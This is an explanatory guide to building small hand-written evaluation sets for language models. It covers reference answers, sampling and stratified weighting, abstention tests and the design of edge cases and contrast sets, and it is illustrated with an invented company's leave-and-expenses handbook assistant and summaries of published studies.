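# Building a small evaluation set for language model reliability: reference answers, edge cases and tests of saying "I don't know"

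## What is a small evaluation set, and what can it tell you?

A small evaluation set is a fixed list of questions and reference answers that people write by hand to measure how well a language model does one job. It usually has a few dozen to a few hundred questions. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a response to the text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. The testers put each question to the model, compare its response with the reference answer, and count how many match. They never train the model on the list, because a model that had already seen the answers could score well from memory.

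There are many published tests of language models, called benchmarks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares running a benchmark to setting an exam, with a question paper, an answer key, a marking scale and someone to do the marking. A small private evaluation set works the same way, but it tests only whether a particular model can do one specific job.

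### One item in full

Take an invented company that wants an assistant to answer staff questions from its leave and expenses handbook. (The company, the handbook and every test figure given for them are invented.) When an employee asks something, software finds the relevant passage and passes it to the model along with the question. To test the assistant the company writes 120 items. An item is one question together with its reference answer and the rule for grading it, and a complete record looks like this:

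| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | I have eight days of leave left at the end of December. How many can I carry into next year, and by when do I have to use them? |
| Supplied text | "The leave year runs from 1 January to 31 December. Employees may carry up to five days of unused leave into the next leave year and must take them by 31 March." |
| Reference answer | Five days, by 31 March |
| Source page | Handbook, page 14 |
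| Date checked | 2 November 2026 |
| Stratum | Typical |
| Grading rule | Correct: gives both the five days and the 31 March deadline, in any wording. Wrong: gives a definite answer that omits or changes either one. Abstention: gives no definite answer. |

The reference answer, which many authors call the ground truth, is the answer the company has recorded as correct. It is one person's reading of page 14 on one day in November, so the record includes the page number and date. If the company raises the limit to eight days in January, the reference answer becomes wrong even though nobody has changed it.

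The grader, which applies the rule in the last row, can be a person, a simple program or a second language model (an "LLM judge"). The rule has to settle in advance how to grade awkward cases, such as a response that gives the five days but omits the deadline. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on the same response. Records can be shorter. The sample in *Evaluation Methods and Datasets*, an Aalto University course page, has only a question, the document the answer should cite and a phrase it must contain. That is enough for a program to check a response, but it doesn't show when anyone last confirmed the answer.

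An abstention is a response in which the model declines to give a definite answer, by saying "I don't know", asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise in the question. Abstaining on the item above would be a small failure, because the supplied text contains the answer. Other items are deliberately unanswerable. If an employee asks how much leave a contractor gets and the handbook covers only employees, the right response is to say that the handbook doesn't cover contractors.

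The 120 items fall into three groups, or strata, that the company reports separately: 70 typical questions, 20 edge cases and 30 unanswerable questions. Edge cases are answerable questions at a limit or with an unusual combination of conditions, where a mistake is more likely or more serious. Two models each gave one response per item.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 answerable items: correct | 81 | 72 |
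| 90 answerable items: wrong | 9 | 3 |
| 90 answerable items: abstained | 0 | 15 |
| 30 unanswerable items: abstained | 6 | 27 |
| 30 unanswerable items: gave a definite answer | 24 | 3 |

GOV.UK Chat is an assistant of this kind, answering the British public's questions only from official guidance. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the assistant's accuracy and answer rate separately. Accuracy was 90% across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest measurement, and the answer rate was 88% on questions within its scope. The assessors were strict in the same way as the rule for the leave question, and many of the answers they marked inaccurate had addressed part of what the user asked.

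### Capability and reliability

An employee asks the carry-over question on Monday and gets the right answer, but a colleague who asks it in the same words on Tuesday gets a wrong one. This happens because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, warns evaluators that some variation persists even with the randomness setting at zero.

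So there are two things to ask about a model and a task. Capability is whether the model can ever do it. Reliability, for the purposes of a handbook assistant, is whether it gives the correct answer every time, and declines when there is no correct answer to give. Researchers measure the difference by repeating the task. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

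- the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which the literature calls pass@k;
- the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*, which it calls pass^k.

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 75%, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is about 42%. The gap grows with more attempts.

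Current models show a gap between succeeding at a task once and succeeding every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, twenty times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them, but its estimated rate of succeeding all twenty times was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the best all-twenty rate, at 47.53%. On 17 engineering programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best rate of succeeding three times out of three was 78.8%. Both studies used long tasks with many steps. A question about annual leave is much easier, so the gap may not be the same size for questions about a handbook.

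An average also hides how failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts in the business tasks. If every task had had that same chance of success, the model would have succeeded twenty times in a row on only about one task in 50,000. It did so on 46.89% of tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, this pattern is better than scattered failures because a team can find a fixed group of bad tasks and work around it, but can do little about failures that occur in different places on each run.

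Whether more capable models are more reliable depends partly on how reliability is measured. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models generally made fewer mistakes on simple questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen a good deal but reliability only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Vendrow and colleagues counted errors, while Rabanser and colleagues scored consistency separately from correctness. Under the second approach, a model that fails a task on all five attempts counts as perfectly consistent on it. That kind of consistency doesn't help an employee who gets the same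 wrong deadline every time, so the definition above also requires correct answers.

### Why 95% on a public test does not settle the matter

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 95% on a well-known benchmark. The first problem for the company with the handbook is that none of the benchmark's questions concern its leave rules. Psychologists who design tests use the term content validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether the tasks in a test represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A test of school mathematics may have excellent content validity for school mathematics but not for questions about leave rules.

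Vendrow and colleagues describe a life cycle in which researchers publish a benchmark that models mostly fail, and scores then climb to around 90 or 95%. Researchers then call the benchmark "saturated", blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to something harder, with little reason to check whether the questions are really at fault. When Vendrow and colleagues tested models on versions of fifteen old benchmarks that they had cleaned of errors, they found that some of the remaining failures were the models' own mistakes.

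Whether 95% accuracy is enough depends on how the system is used. At that rate, an assistant that handles 200 questions a week gives ten wrong answers. IMDA says there is no universal pass mark, because a tool for medical diagnosis needs a different level of accuracy from one that handles customer enquiries. Rabanser and colleagues write that a system that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant when someone checks its work and unacceptable when no one does.

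Even when a score comes from the right assistant, a good average across all topics can include poor accuracy on one of them. A few months after the 90% figure for GOV.UK Chat appeared, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tried the chatbot on tax. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the group found the tool helps people find the right page, but that its accuracy may still be limited.

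### Three uses of a set

What a good set looks like depends on what its owners want from it, and they tend to want three different things.

The team may want to find out how the assistant fails. For this it needs hard, unusual questions, and the percentage score hardly matters. Anthropic advises starting with tasks that the system mostly gets wrong. The result is a list of failures, such as confusing calendar days with working days or applying the UK mileage rate to trips abroad. If the assistant scores 100%, the team needs to find harder questions.

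The team may want to catch a regression, which is something that used to work but stopped working after a change, such as a new model, a reworded instruction or a different way of searching the handbook. For this it needs questions that the assistant already answers correctly, so that nearly all of them should pass and any failure is worth investigating. It also has to compare results question by question. If five answers go from wrong to right and another five go from right to wrong, the total stays the same, but five employees who used to get good answers now get bad ones. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which each new version should improve on at least one of six criteria without getting worse on the others. Factual accuracy and reliability are separate criteria among the six. Much of the appeal of such checks is their speed.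 Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* describes a team that spent about four weeks building its tests and then ran dozens of experiments in the next two.

Or they may want to estimate how often the assistant will be wrong, or whether Model A is better than Model B. This is the most demanding use because the items have to represent all the questions that staff will ask. Yan gives the example of a product that must have fewer than 5% defects. A test of 200 responses finds a defect rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval (a range computed so that it would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples) runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the team cannot yet say that it has met the limit.

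One list of questions can serve all three purposes only with some care. A set built from complaints is excellent for studying failures, but it will badly overstate how often they happen because it leaves out the questions that caused no trouble. A team that has adjusted its assistant until every regression item passes cannot report 100% as the assistant's accuracy.

### What a score depends on

Whatever the set is used for, a score depends on which questions the team chose, whether the reference answers are right, how the grader marked the responses, and chance.

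Model A answered 66 of the 70 typical questions and 15 of the 20 edge cases correctly, for a total of 81 out of 90. It would probably have scored lower if the set had included more edge cases. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean. The company can count the first exactly for a given run, but the second is the accuracy its staff will experience when they use the model.

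With a wrong reference answer, a grader will mark a correct response wrong and may mark a wrong one correct. A careless grading rule causes the same errors even when the reference answer is right. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. Among other faults, the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

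Chance affects the score through both the questions the company wrote and the responses the model gave that day. If the company ran the same 120 items again tomorrow, Model A might get 79 or 83 of the answerable ones right, even if the model and the handbook hadn't changed.

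## Which questions represent the work the model will do?

Before anyone writes a question, the company has to decide which requests the score should cover. Statisticians call this group the target population. For the handbook assistant, it could be every question about leave or expenses that employees type into it during 2027. Changing who is asking, what they ask about or the period covered changes which questions belong in the set. If the company lets contractors use the assistant, questions about contractors' leave will no longer be rare. Employees mostly ask about carrying leave over in December, so a set drawn from June's requests would contain almost none of those questions.

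The team should write the definition down before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that the questions the model got wrong were out of scope. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of software that detects grievances in written sentences, fixed the full list of eligible sentences before scoring them.

### Drawing questions from a log

If staff already use the assistant, or an older one, there is a log of what they asked. The simplest way to use it is to have a program draw a simple random sample, which gives every question in the log the same chance of selection.

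Random selection matters because the team will never check most of the log. Suppose the log holds 2,000 answerable questions, and the team checks the answers to 90 of them and finds 81 correct. (These figures, like all the others for this company, are invented.) By themselves, those 90 results are consistent with an accuracy from about 4% to 99.6%, because the other 1,910 answers could all be wrong or all be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates such bounds from the much narrower range that random sampling justifies. If only half the answers in the log were correct, a random sample of 90 would almost never contain 81 correct ones, but the team can't make that calculation for questions that a colleague picked by hand.

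A simple random sample contains few rare questions. If edge cases are 5% of the log, a sample of 90 will have four or five of them, which is too few to show how well the model handles them. Stratified sampling solves this. The team sorts the log into groups, called strata, decides how many items it wants from each, and picks them at random. It could take 70 typical questions and 20 edge cases, as in the handbook set. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), which covers human checks of documents categorised by a language model, shows that well-chosen strata can also make the overall estimate more precise. The handbook set doesn't gain this precision, because 20 of its 90 items come from a small part of the traffic. On Model A's figures, its overall estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 90, but the company learns much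 more about edge cases.

Teams also select items deliberately. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, list several ways to do this, such as taking requests that had unusually slow responses, were flagged by another model as likely failures, or drew complaints. These methods find failures faster than random sampling, but each misses certain kinds. A model that flags failures tends to flag the kinds it can already detect. Complaints leave out problems that users never report, and an employee who gets a plausible but wrong deadline has no reason to complain until the deadline passes. Husain and Shankar therefore advise keeping some random items in every batch.

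| How the team picked the items | What it can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole log | Roughly how accurate the model is over the whole log | How it handles rare questions |
| At random within each stratum | How accurate it is in each stratum and, after weighting, over the whole log | Overall accuracy from a plain count of correct answers |
| By hand, from complaints, important tasks or suspected weak points | That certain failures happen, and whether a later version fixes them | How often those failures happen |

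The grievance study used the same division. It drew one random group of sentences and two targeted groups, and based claims about all sentences only on the random group or on a sample reweighted to match the population.

A random sample can also lose its value if the team throws out awkward questions after the draw. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from scientists' real requests to AI agents, describes this happening in published benchmarks. WildBench kept 1,024 challenging tasks out of more than a million logged conversations. RealClawBench sampled real sessions between developers and agents, but kept a task only if its makers could write a program to check the result. At the company, someone might draw the question "Can I claim for lunch with a client who used to work here?", find that two managers disagree about it, and quietly replace it with an easier one. A few such replacements will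 raise the score. It is better to list the dropped questions and the reasons for dropping them, and to report how many there were.

### Before there are any logs

A new assistant has no log, so the company can go through the questions staff have emailed to HR or ask staff what they have recently wanted to know. Both methods distort the mix of questions somewhat. People email HR when they can't find the answer themselves, so the inbox probably has a larger share of hard questions than a chatbot would receive. Staff who are surveyed tend to recall recent problems and forget small ones.

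In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested an assistant for students at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They surveyed enrolled students about which questions they had recently needed answered about their studies, and had 322 questions from 89 people after removing duplicates. The questions averaged 6.8 words, and typical ones were "Session end date?" and "Timetable?". A quarter of the questions that a fixed web page could answer needed the same page, the academic calendar. For 157 of the 322 questions, they found no single fixed page with the answer, because the question was too vague or was about something personal or changeable.

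They warn that people may write more briefly in a survey than in a conversation, and that 322 questions from 89 students are not 322 independent observations. They still recommend that any team collect 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch. This would take the handbook company perhaps an afternoon, and a few months after launch the company can replace these questions with a sample from the log.

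### Questions written by a model

Asking a language model to write 100 questions and answers from the handbook is much quicker. About 31% of the benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* reviewed took at least some of their items from a language model. Generated questions help check that the assistant can find every part of the handbook, but they are a poor guide to what staff will ask.

Kucia and Gawlik compared their students' questions with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had written from the same faculty documents. The model's questions averaged 15.7 words. Only 8.3% were about class schedules, against 27.0% of the students' questions, and none were in the academic calendar category. Questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the model's set as in the students'. Because the model wrote its questions from the documents, every one had an answer in them. A company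 that used only questions like these could not test whether its assistant says "I don't know" when it should.

The difference also affected which search method looked best. Like the handbook assistant, the students' assistant depends on a search step, and Kucia and Gawlik compared three methods by how often the right page was among the top five results. The methods scored 82%, 85% and 90% on the model's questions, and 53%, 55% and 53% on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, which is a little strong, since the gap between 53% and 55% is three questions out of 165. But the method that scored 90% did lose its advantage, and it took eight times as long per question as the fastest one. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would also have scored 55% on the students' questions.

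Having the model write more questions would not have helped. When Kucia and Gawlik drew random subsets of 165 model-written questions, the best search method scored at least 82% on every subset. An earlier comparison, *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), also found that assistants of this type consistently did worse on questions from people than on model-written ones.

A separate problem arises if the model that writes the test also takes it. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and then all seven took every test. Each model's score was its accuracy divided by the group average. Models scored higher on their own tests than on human-written ones, by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. Wrong reference answers accounted for 67% of this advantage in mathematics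 and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the grader marks it correct. The rest of the advantage came from the choice of topics and the style of the questions.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that the language of the test matters too. They had three models write passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate one another's passages into English and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. With chatbot questions in English or Korean, this self-preference was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, though GPT-4.1 still placed itself about a fifth of a rank higher than the other two models placed it. This fits with the results of Yuan and colleagues, who tested in English. The chatbot questions had no answer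 key, so the largest cause of the bias Yuan and colleagues measured was absent.

The handbook company can therefore have a model draft questions, provided a person takes the reference answers from the handbook rather than from the model. That person should also compare the drafts with a few dozen real questions and rewrite or drop any drafts that no employee would ask. If the company is choosing between Model A and Model B, a different model should write the drafts.

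### Weighting the strata by traffic

Edge cases are 20 of the 90 answerable items in the handbook set, or 22%. Suppose that only 5% of the answerable questions staff really ask are edge cases, and 95% are typical. The company then has to weight each stratum by its share of the traffic:

accuracy = the sum, over all strata, of (share of traffic × accuracy in that stratum)

For Model A, which got 66 of the 70 typical questions and 15 of the 20 edge cases right, this gives

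0.95 × 66/70 + 0.05 × 15/20 = 0.896 + 0.038 = 0.933, or about 93.3%.

The unweighted accuracy is 81 out of 90, or 90.0%. Staff would see that accuracy if 22% of their questions were edge cases. At a company where many people work part-time or across borders, edge cases might make up 30% of questions, and the same test results would then give 88.5%.

The shares are easy to estimate, because sorting a question into a stratum doesn't require knowing its answer. If someone sorts 400 random questions from the log and finds 20 edge cases, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%. An error of that size changes Model A's estimated accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

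The accuracy within each stratum is harder to defend. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out, the validity of a stratified estimate depends on random sampling within the strata as well as on the weights. If an expert invented the 20 edge cases, the model's 75% accuracy on them may not match its accuracy on the edge cases that staff bring. This hardly affects the total, which would still be 92.1% if the true figure for edge cases were 50%. But it matters a great deal to employees with unusual contracts, so the company should report the edge-case result separately whatever the total is. A single figure for all traffic would also need a weight for unanswerable questions, and that weight can decide which of the two models scores higher.

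### What happens when the mix changes

Published benchmarks usually count every question equally, as if the questions were a random sample of somebody's work. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how much scores and rankings depend on this equal weighting. They recalculated scores on four well-known benchmarks using 100,000 random sets of weights, with between 8 and 14 models per benchmark, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 2. On three of the benchmarks, a model's accuracy could change by as much as 10%. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places under about half of the weightings. On the fourth benchmark, which tests how well models summarise news stories, scores moved by 3% at most and rankings almost never changed. They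 also tried weights based on which questions the models tended to get right or wrong together, and these moved some models by as many as five places.

Random weights don't correspond to any real workload, and two models that swap places half the time are practically tied. So the study gives a reason to distrust a small gap between two models if the mix of questions in the test differs from the mix the model will face in use, but no reason to distrust a large gap. The models in the study are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any two models with different strengths.

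Later work examined how people phrase their requests. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the detailed problem statements in a programming benchmark with the sparse requests that real users write. All seven models solved fewer tasks, by an average of 6.4 percentage points, and MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. By contrast, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning, and concluded that benchmarks overstate how good models are but still compare them reasonably well. The results probably differ because a paraphrase keeps all the information in the question, while a real user often leaves some out, and models vary in how well they cope with that. A handbook set should therefore keep the wording staff used, including the spelling mistakes and missing details.

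### Does the test measure what its name says?

A set can match the traffic closely and still not measure what its owners say it does. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a test score is evidence about the thing the test is named after. The carry-over question in the handbook set comes with the correct passage from page 14. If every item supplies the right passage, the set measures how well the model reads the handbook. But the assistant staff will use has to find the passage first, and in the Warsaw tests the search step often failed on real questions. The company could fairly call its result "accuracy when given the right passage", but "accuracy of the assistant" would be misleading. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can produce the same score each time while leaving out part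 of what it should cover.

*Measuring what Matters*, which Andrew Bean of Oxford led, looked at how often published benchmarks have this kind of weakness. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, 46,114 papers in all, and narrowed them down with keywords, a language model and finally 29 expert reviewers to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. The reviewers answered the same set of questions about each one. They found that

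- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness;
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27.0% took some that way;
- 7.0% relied on random sampling alone;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

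These counts involve some judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. But an error of a few points would not change the finding that most benchmark papers compare models without checking whether chance could explain the difference.

The review gives an example of what can go wrong with easily available items. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers. The company would have the same problem if it took its items from HR's FAQ page, where someone has tidied up the wording and left out the hard cases. The review considers GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring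 how well models solve such problems, but calls for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be useful in practice. These are selected cases, so they can't show how common such failures are.

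The review ends with eight recommendations, which the team also offers as an interactive checklist. Several of them take a small team an hour or less:

- Write one sentence that says what the set measures and one that says what it leaves out, for example "leave and expenses questions from UK employees; not payroll, and not the search step".
- If the job has separate parts, test them separately. The company could run the 120 items once with the correct passage supplied and once with the assistant's own search.
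- Check that a model isn't losing marks for something irrelevant, such as writing "31/3" where the reference answer has "31 March".
- Include some questions in two or three different wordings, because models can be sensitive to small changes in phrasing.
- Read the wrong answers and sort them by cause. If most of Model A's nine errors came from misreading dates, the set has found a real weakness in handling leave rules. If most came from the format of the answer, the team should change the items before it blames the model.

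## How do you choose edge cases?

A random sample of the log contains so few edge cases that the company has to search for or write most of them. The most dependable way is to start from a rule in the handbook. Someone lists every condition that can change the rule's answer, then writes questions at the points where a mistake is most likely or would be most serious. A question that can't be answered from the handbook belongs with the unanswerable items.

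### One rule, nine questions

Suppose the handbook says that leave accrues after 90 days. Nobody can write a reliable reference answer from that sentence, because it leaves open whether weekends count and whether an employee's first day is day 0 or day 1. When the team asks, HR replaces it with a fuller rule (invented, like the rest of the handbook):

"Employees earn leave after their first 90 calendar days, counting the day they start as day 1. Days of unpaid absence do not count, except unpaid parental leave. Employees who transfer from a sister company earn leave from day 1 instead."

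The answer depends on length of service, unpaid absence, the reason for the absence, and whether the person transferred.

| Question: am I earning leave yet? | What it tests | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Today is my 89th day. | Just below the limit | No |
| Today is my 90th day. | At the limit | No, from tomorrow |
| Today is my 91st day. | Just above the limit | Yes |
| Today is my 95th day, but I took ten days unpaid. | An exception | No, only 85 days count |
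| Today is my 95th day, and I took ten days of unpaid parental leave. | An exception to the exception | Yes |
| I transferred from our sister company 30 days ago. | Two rules that conflict | Yes |
| Today is my 91st day, and I worked from home for five of them. | An irrelevant detail | Yes |
| started 3 aug, its 31 oct now, do i get hols | Unusual wording, and dates to count | No, from 1 November |
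| Today is my 70th day. My manager says everyone earns leave from day 60. | A confident but wrong claim | No |

A model that treats "after 90 days" as "from day 90" will get only the day-90 question wrong. The day-91 question is needed to catch a model that answers "no" for everyone near the limit, since that answer is correct for days 89 and 90. Questions about days 30 and 200 would reveal neither mistake. If there is room for only two of the questions about days 89, 90 and 91, the company should keep days 90 and 91, because the correct answer changes between them.

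Three lengths of service, three kinds of absence (none, ordinary unpaid and parental) and two transfer statuses already make 18 combinations, and the set has room for only 20 edge cases from the whole handbook. A good way to choose is by how much harm a mistake could do. An employee who thinks leave starts a day early loses very little, but one who misses the notice deadline for parental leave could lose months of it, so that rule should get several edge cases even if hardly anyone asks about it. The leftover questions can go into the regression tests.

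### CheckList and contrast sets

Language researchers worked out two systematic ways of writing such questions in 2020, when most models were small and did a single task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a grid with abilities down the side and types of test across the top. The abilities include handling negation, the order of events, names and typing errors. The three types of test are simple questions that anyone with the ability should get right, changes that should leave the answer alone, and changes that should alter it in a known way. For the handbook, part of the grid might look like this:

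| Ability | Simple question | Change that should not matter | Change that should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting days | Today is my 91st day. Am I earning leave? | Add "I sit on the third floor" | Replace "91st" with "90th" |
| Negation | I haven't used any leave. Can I carry five days over? | Say "all my leave is still unused" | Say "I have used all my leave" |
| Order of events | I booked a hotel after my manager approved the trip. Can I claim it? | Give the manager's name | Replace "after" with "before" |

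Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three systems failed 90% to 100% of the time. BERT, a research model, failed 85% of these sentences. It had scored 91.5% on the reviews containing a negation in its ordinary test of film reviews, but that test did not isolate negation.

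They also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those working unaided wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs they thought worth fixing. Those who had the list of abilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. Adding software that generates variations brought a smaller increase, to 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs. These averages are rough because each group had only six people, but they suggest that a small team can get most of the benefit from a written list.

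*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on changes that alter the answer. Experts took questions from ten existing tests and edited each one slightly, for example by changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked". The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Models' scores fell on all ten tests, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The largest drop, from 79.9 to 54.2, was on DROP, a test of reading passages that contain numbers and dates. The researchers took four of the tests themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited questions were not simply much harder.

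On DROP, a model got every question right in 39% of the contrast sets. The company could similarly give credit for its questions about days 89, 90 and 91 only when a model gets all three right, since a model that always says "no" gets two of them right by luck.

A team needs both changes that should alter the answer and changes that shouldn't. A model that ignores the details of a question will pass every test in which the details shouldn't matter, and only a change that alters the answer will catch it. Most of the edits took one to three minutes each, so twenty should take an hour or less. Gardner and colleagues advise labelling each item in advance with what it tests. They also advise writing the edits without looking at a model's responses, because looking at them would tilt the set towards that model's weaknesses.

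### Do current models still fail on small changes?

The best-known test of this kind for large language models is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, though neither had much effect on some models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Researchers dispute whether the smaller drops are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged most of them statistically significant, but acknowledge that they would not be under a different test that critics consider more suitable.

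The results for irrelevant clauses don't depend on that dispute. One problem, about how many kiwis Oliver has picked over three days, includes the detail that five of them "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five. Clauses like this cut accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, then one of the strongest models. A few of the clauses might make a person hesitate too. A problem about how much more the loaves cost than the muffins includes the condition "if we plan to donate" some of each. A team writing such items can catch these clauses by trying the items on a colleague first.

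More recent models mostly cope with irrelevant text. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 variations of the same 100 problems and gave them to four models. The scores below count heavily altered questions for more:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 98% | 94% | 89% |
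| With irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% |
| With conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% |

The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild hint at the wrong method to a fake command from an administrator. As they grew more forceful, all four models, including the small phi4-mini, eventually fell below 80% of their original accuracy. This is a reason to keep the question about the mistaken manager. A language model wrote the variations and helped check them, so some may be faulty.

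Irrelevant clauses still mislead some models that companies can download and run themselves. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the irrelevant-clause problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released. They traced Llama-3.3-70B's failures to the stage where it selects which calculations to do. A useful distractor therefore suggests a calculation. "I worked from home for five of them" can lead a model to subtract five, while "I sit on the third floor" probably doesn't.

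Stronger models have had more trouble with conditions that a question implies but doesn't state. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash a car and that the car wash was 100 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. It recommended walking in all 20 trials, although the car has to be at the car wash. Telling it where the car was parked, along with other details about the user, raised its success rate only to 30%. Instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised the rate to 85%. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tried six wordings of the question on seven models, and six of the models preferred walking every time. Changing the distance affected their answers more consistently than changing the goal.

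A handbook question can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. An employee writes, "I'm on a sabbatical from 1 January to 30 April. Can I carry five days' leave into the new year?" Five days is within the limit, but carried-over leave expires on 31 March, while the employee is still away. The reference answer should include the expiry problem, and a grader should mark a plain "yes" wrong.

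The instructions given with a question also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the car-wash test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the step-by-step instructions alone, the model was right in all 20 trials. When those instructions were part of longer sets like those used in real products, it was right in six trials with one set and none with the other. So the company should run its edge cases through the finished assistant, with its full instructions, rather than paste them into a bare chat window.

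Some known weaknesses don't need a test item because they won't come up in use. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made mistakes when adding 20-digit numbers without a calculator, but no expense claim will involve numbers that long.

### Turning one failure into a family of items

When a model gets an edge case wrong, the team needs to know whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern. Vendrow and colleagues show how to find out, using a question from DROP in which models had to identify which event happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Several models wrote that the blockade came first but still gave it as their answer.

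Vendrow and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 new historical passages, each with two events in a clear order. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the events in the question, so that a habit of choosing the first-named event could not explain the result. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of the 100 questions wrong, whereas guessing would have got about half wrong. Many other models got at least a quarter wrong, although the median error rate on DROP as a whole was under 3%.

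Vendrow and colleagues found a second pattern by starting from two arithmetic problems. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then said that it had to round up and answered 738. The correct answers to both problems, 737 and 5, had few divisors, so they generated similar problems whose answers had different numbers of divisors. The model rounded up unnecessarily 20% of the time when the answer was prime, and less often as the number of divisors rose. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but evaluators can still use the method by reading a model's working, guessing the cause of an error, and writing new items that vary only that cause.

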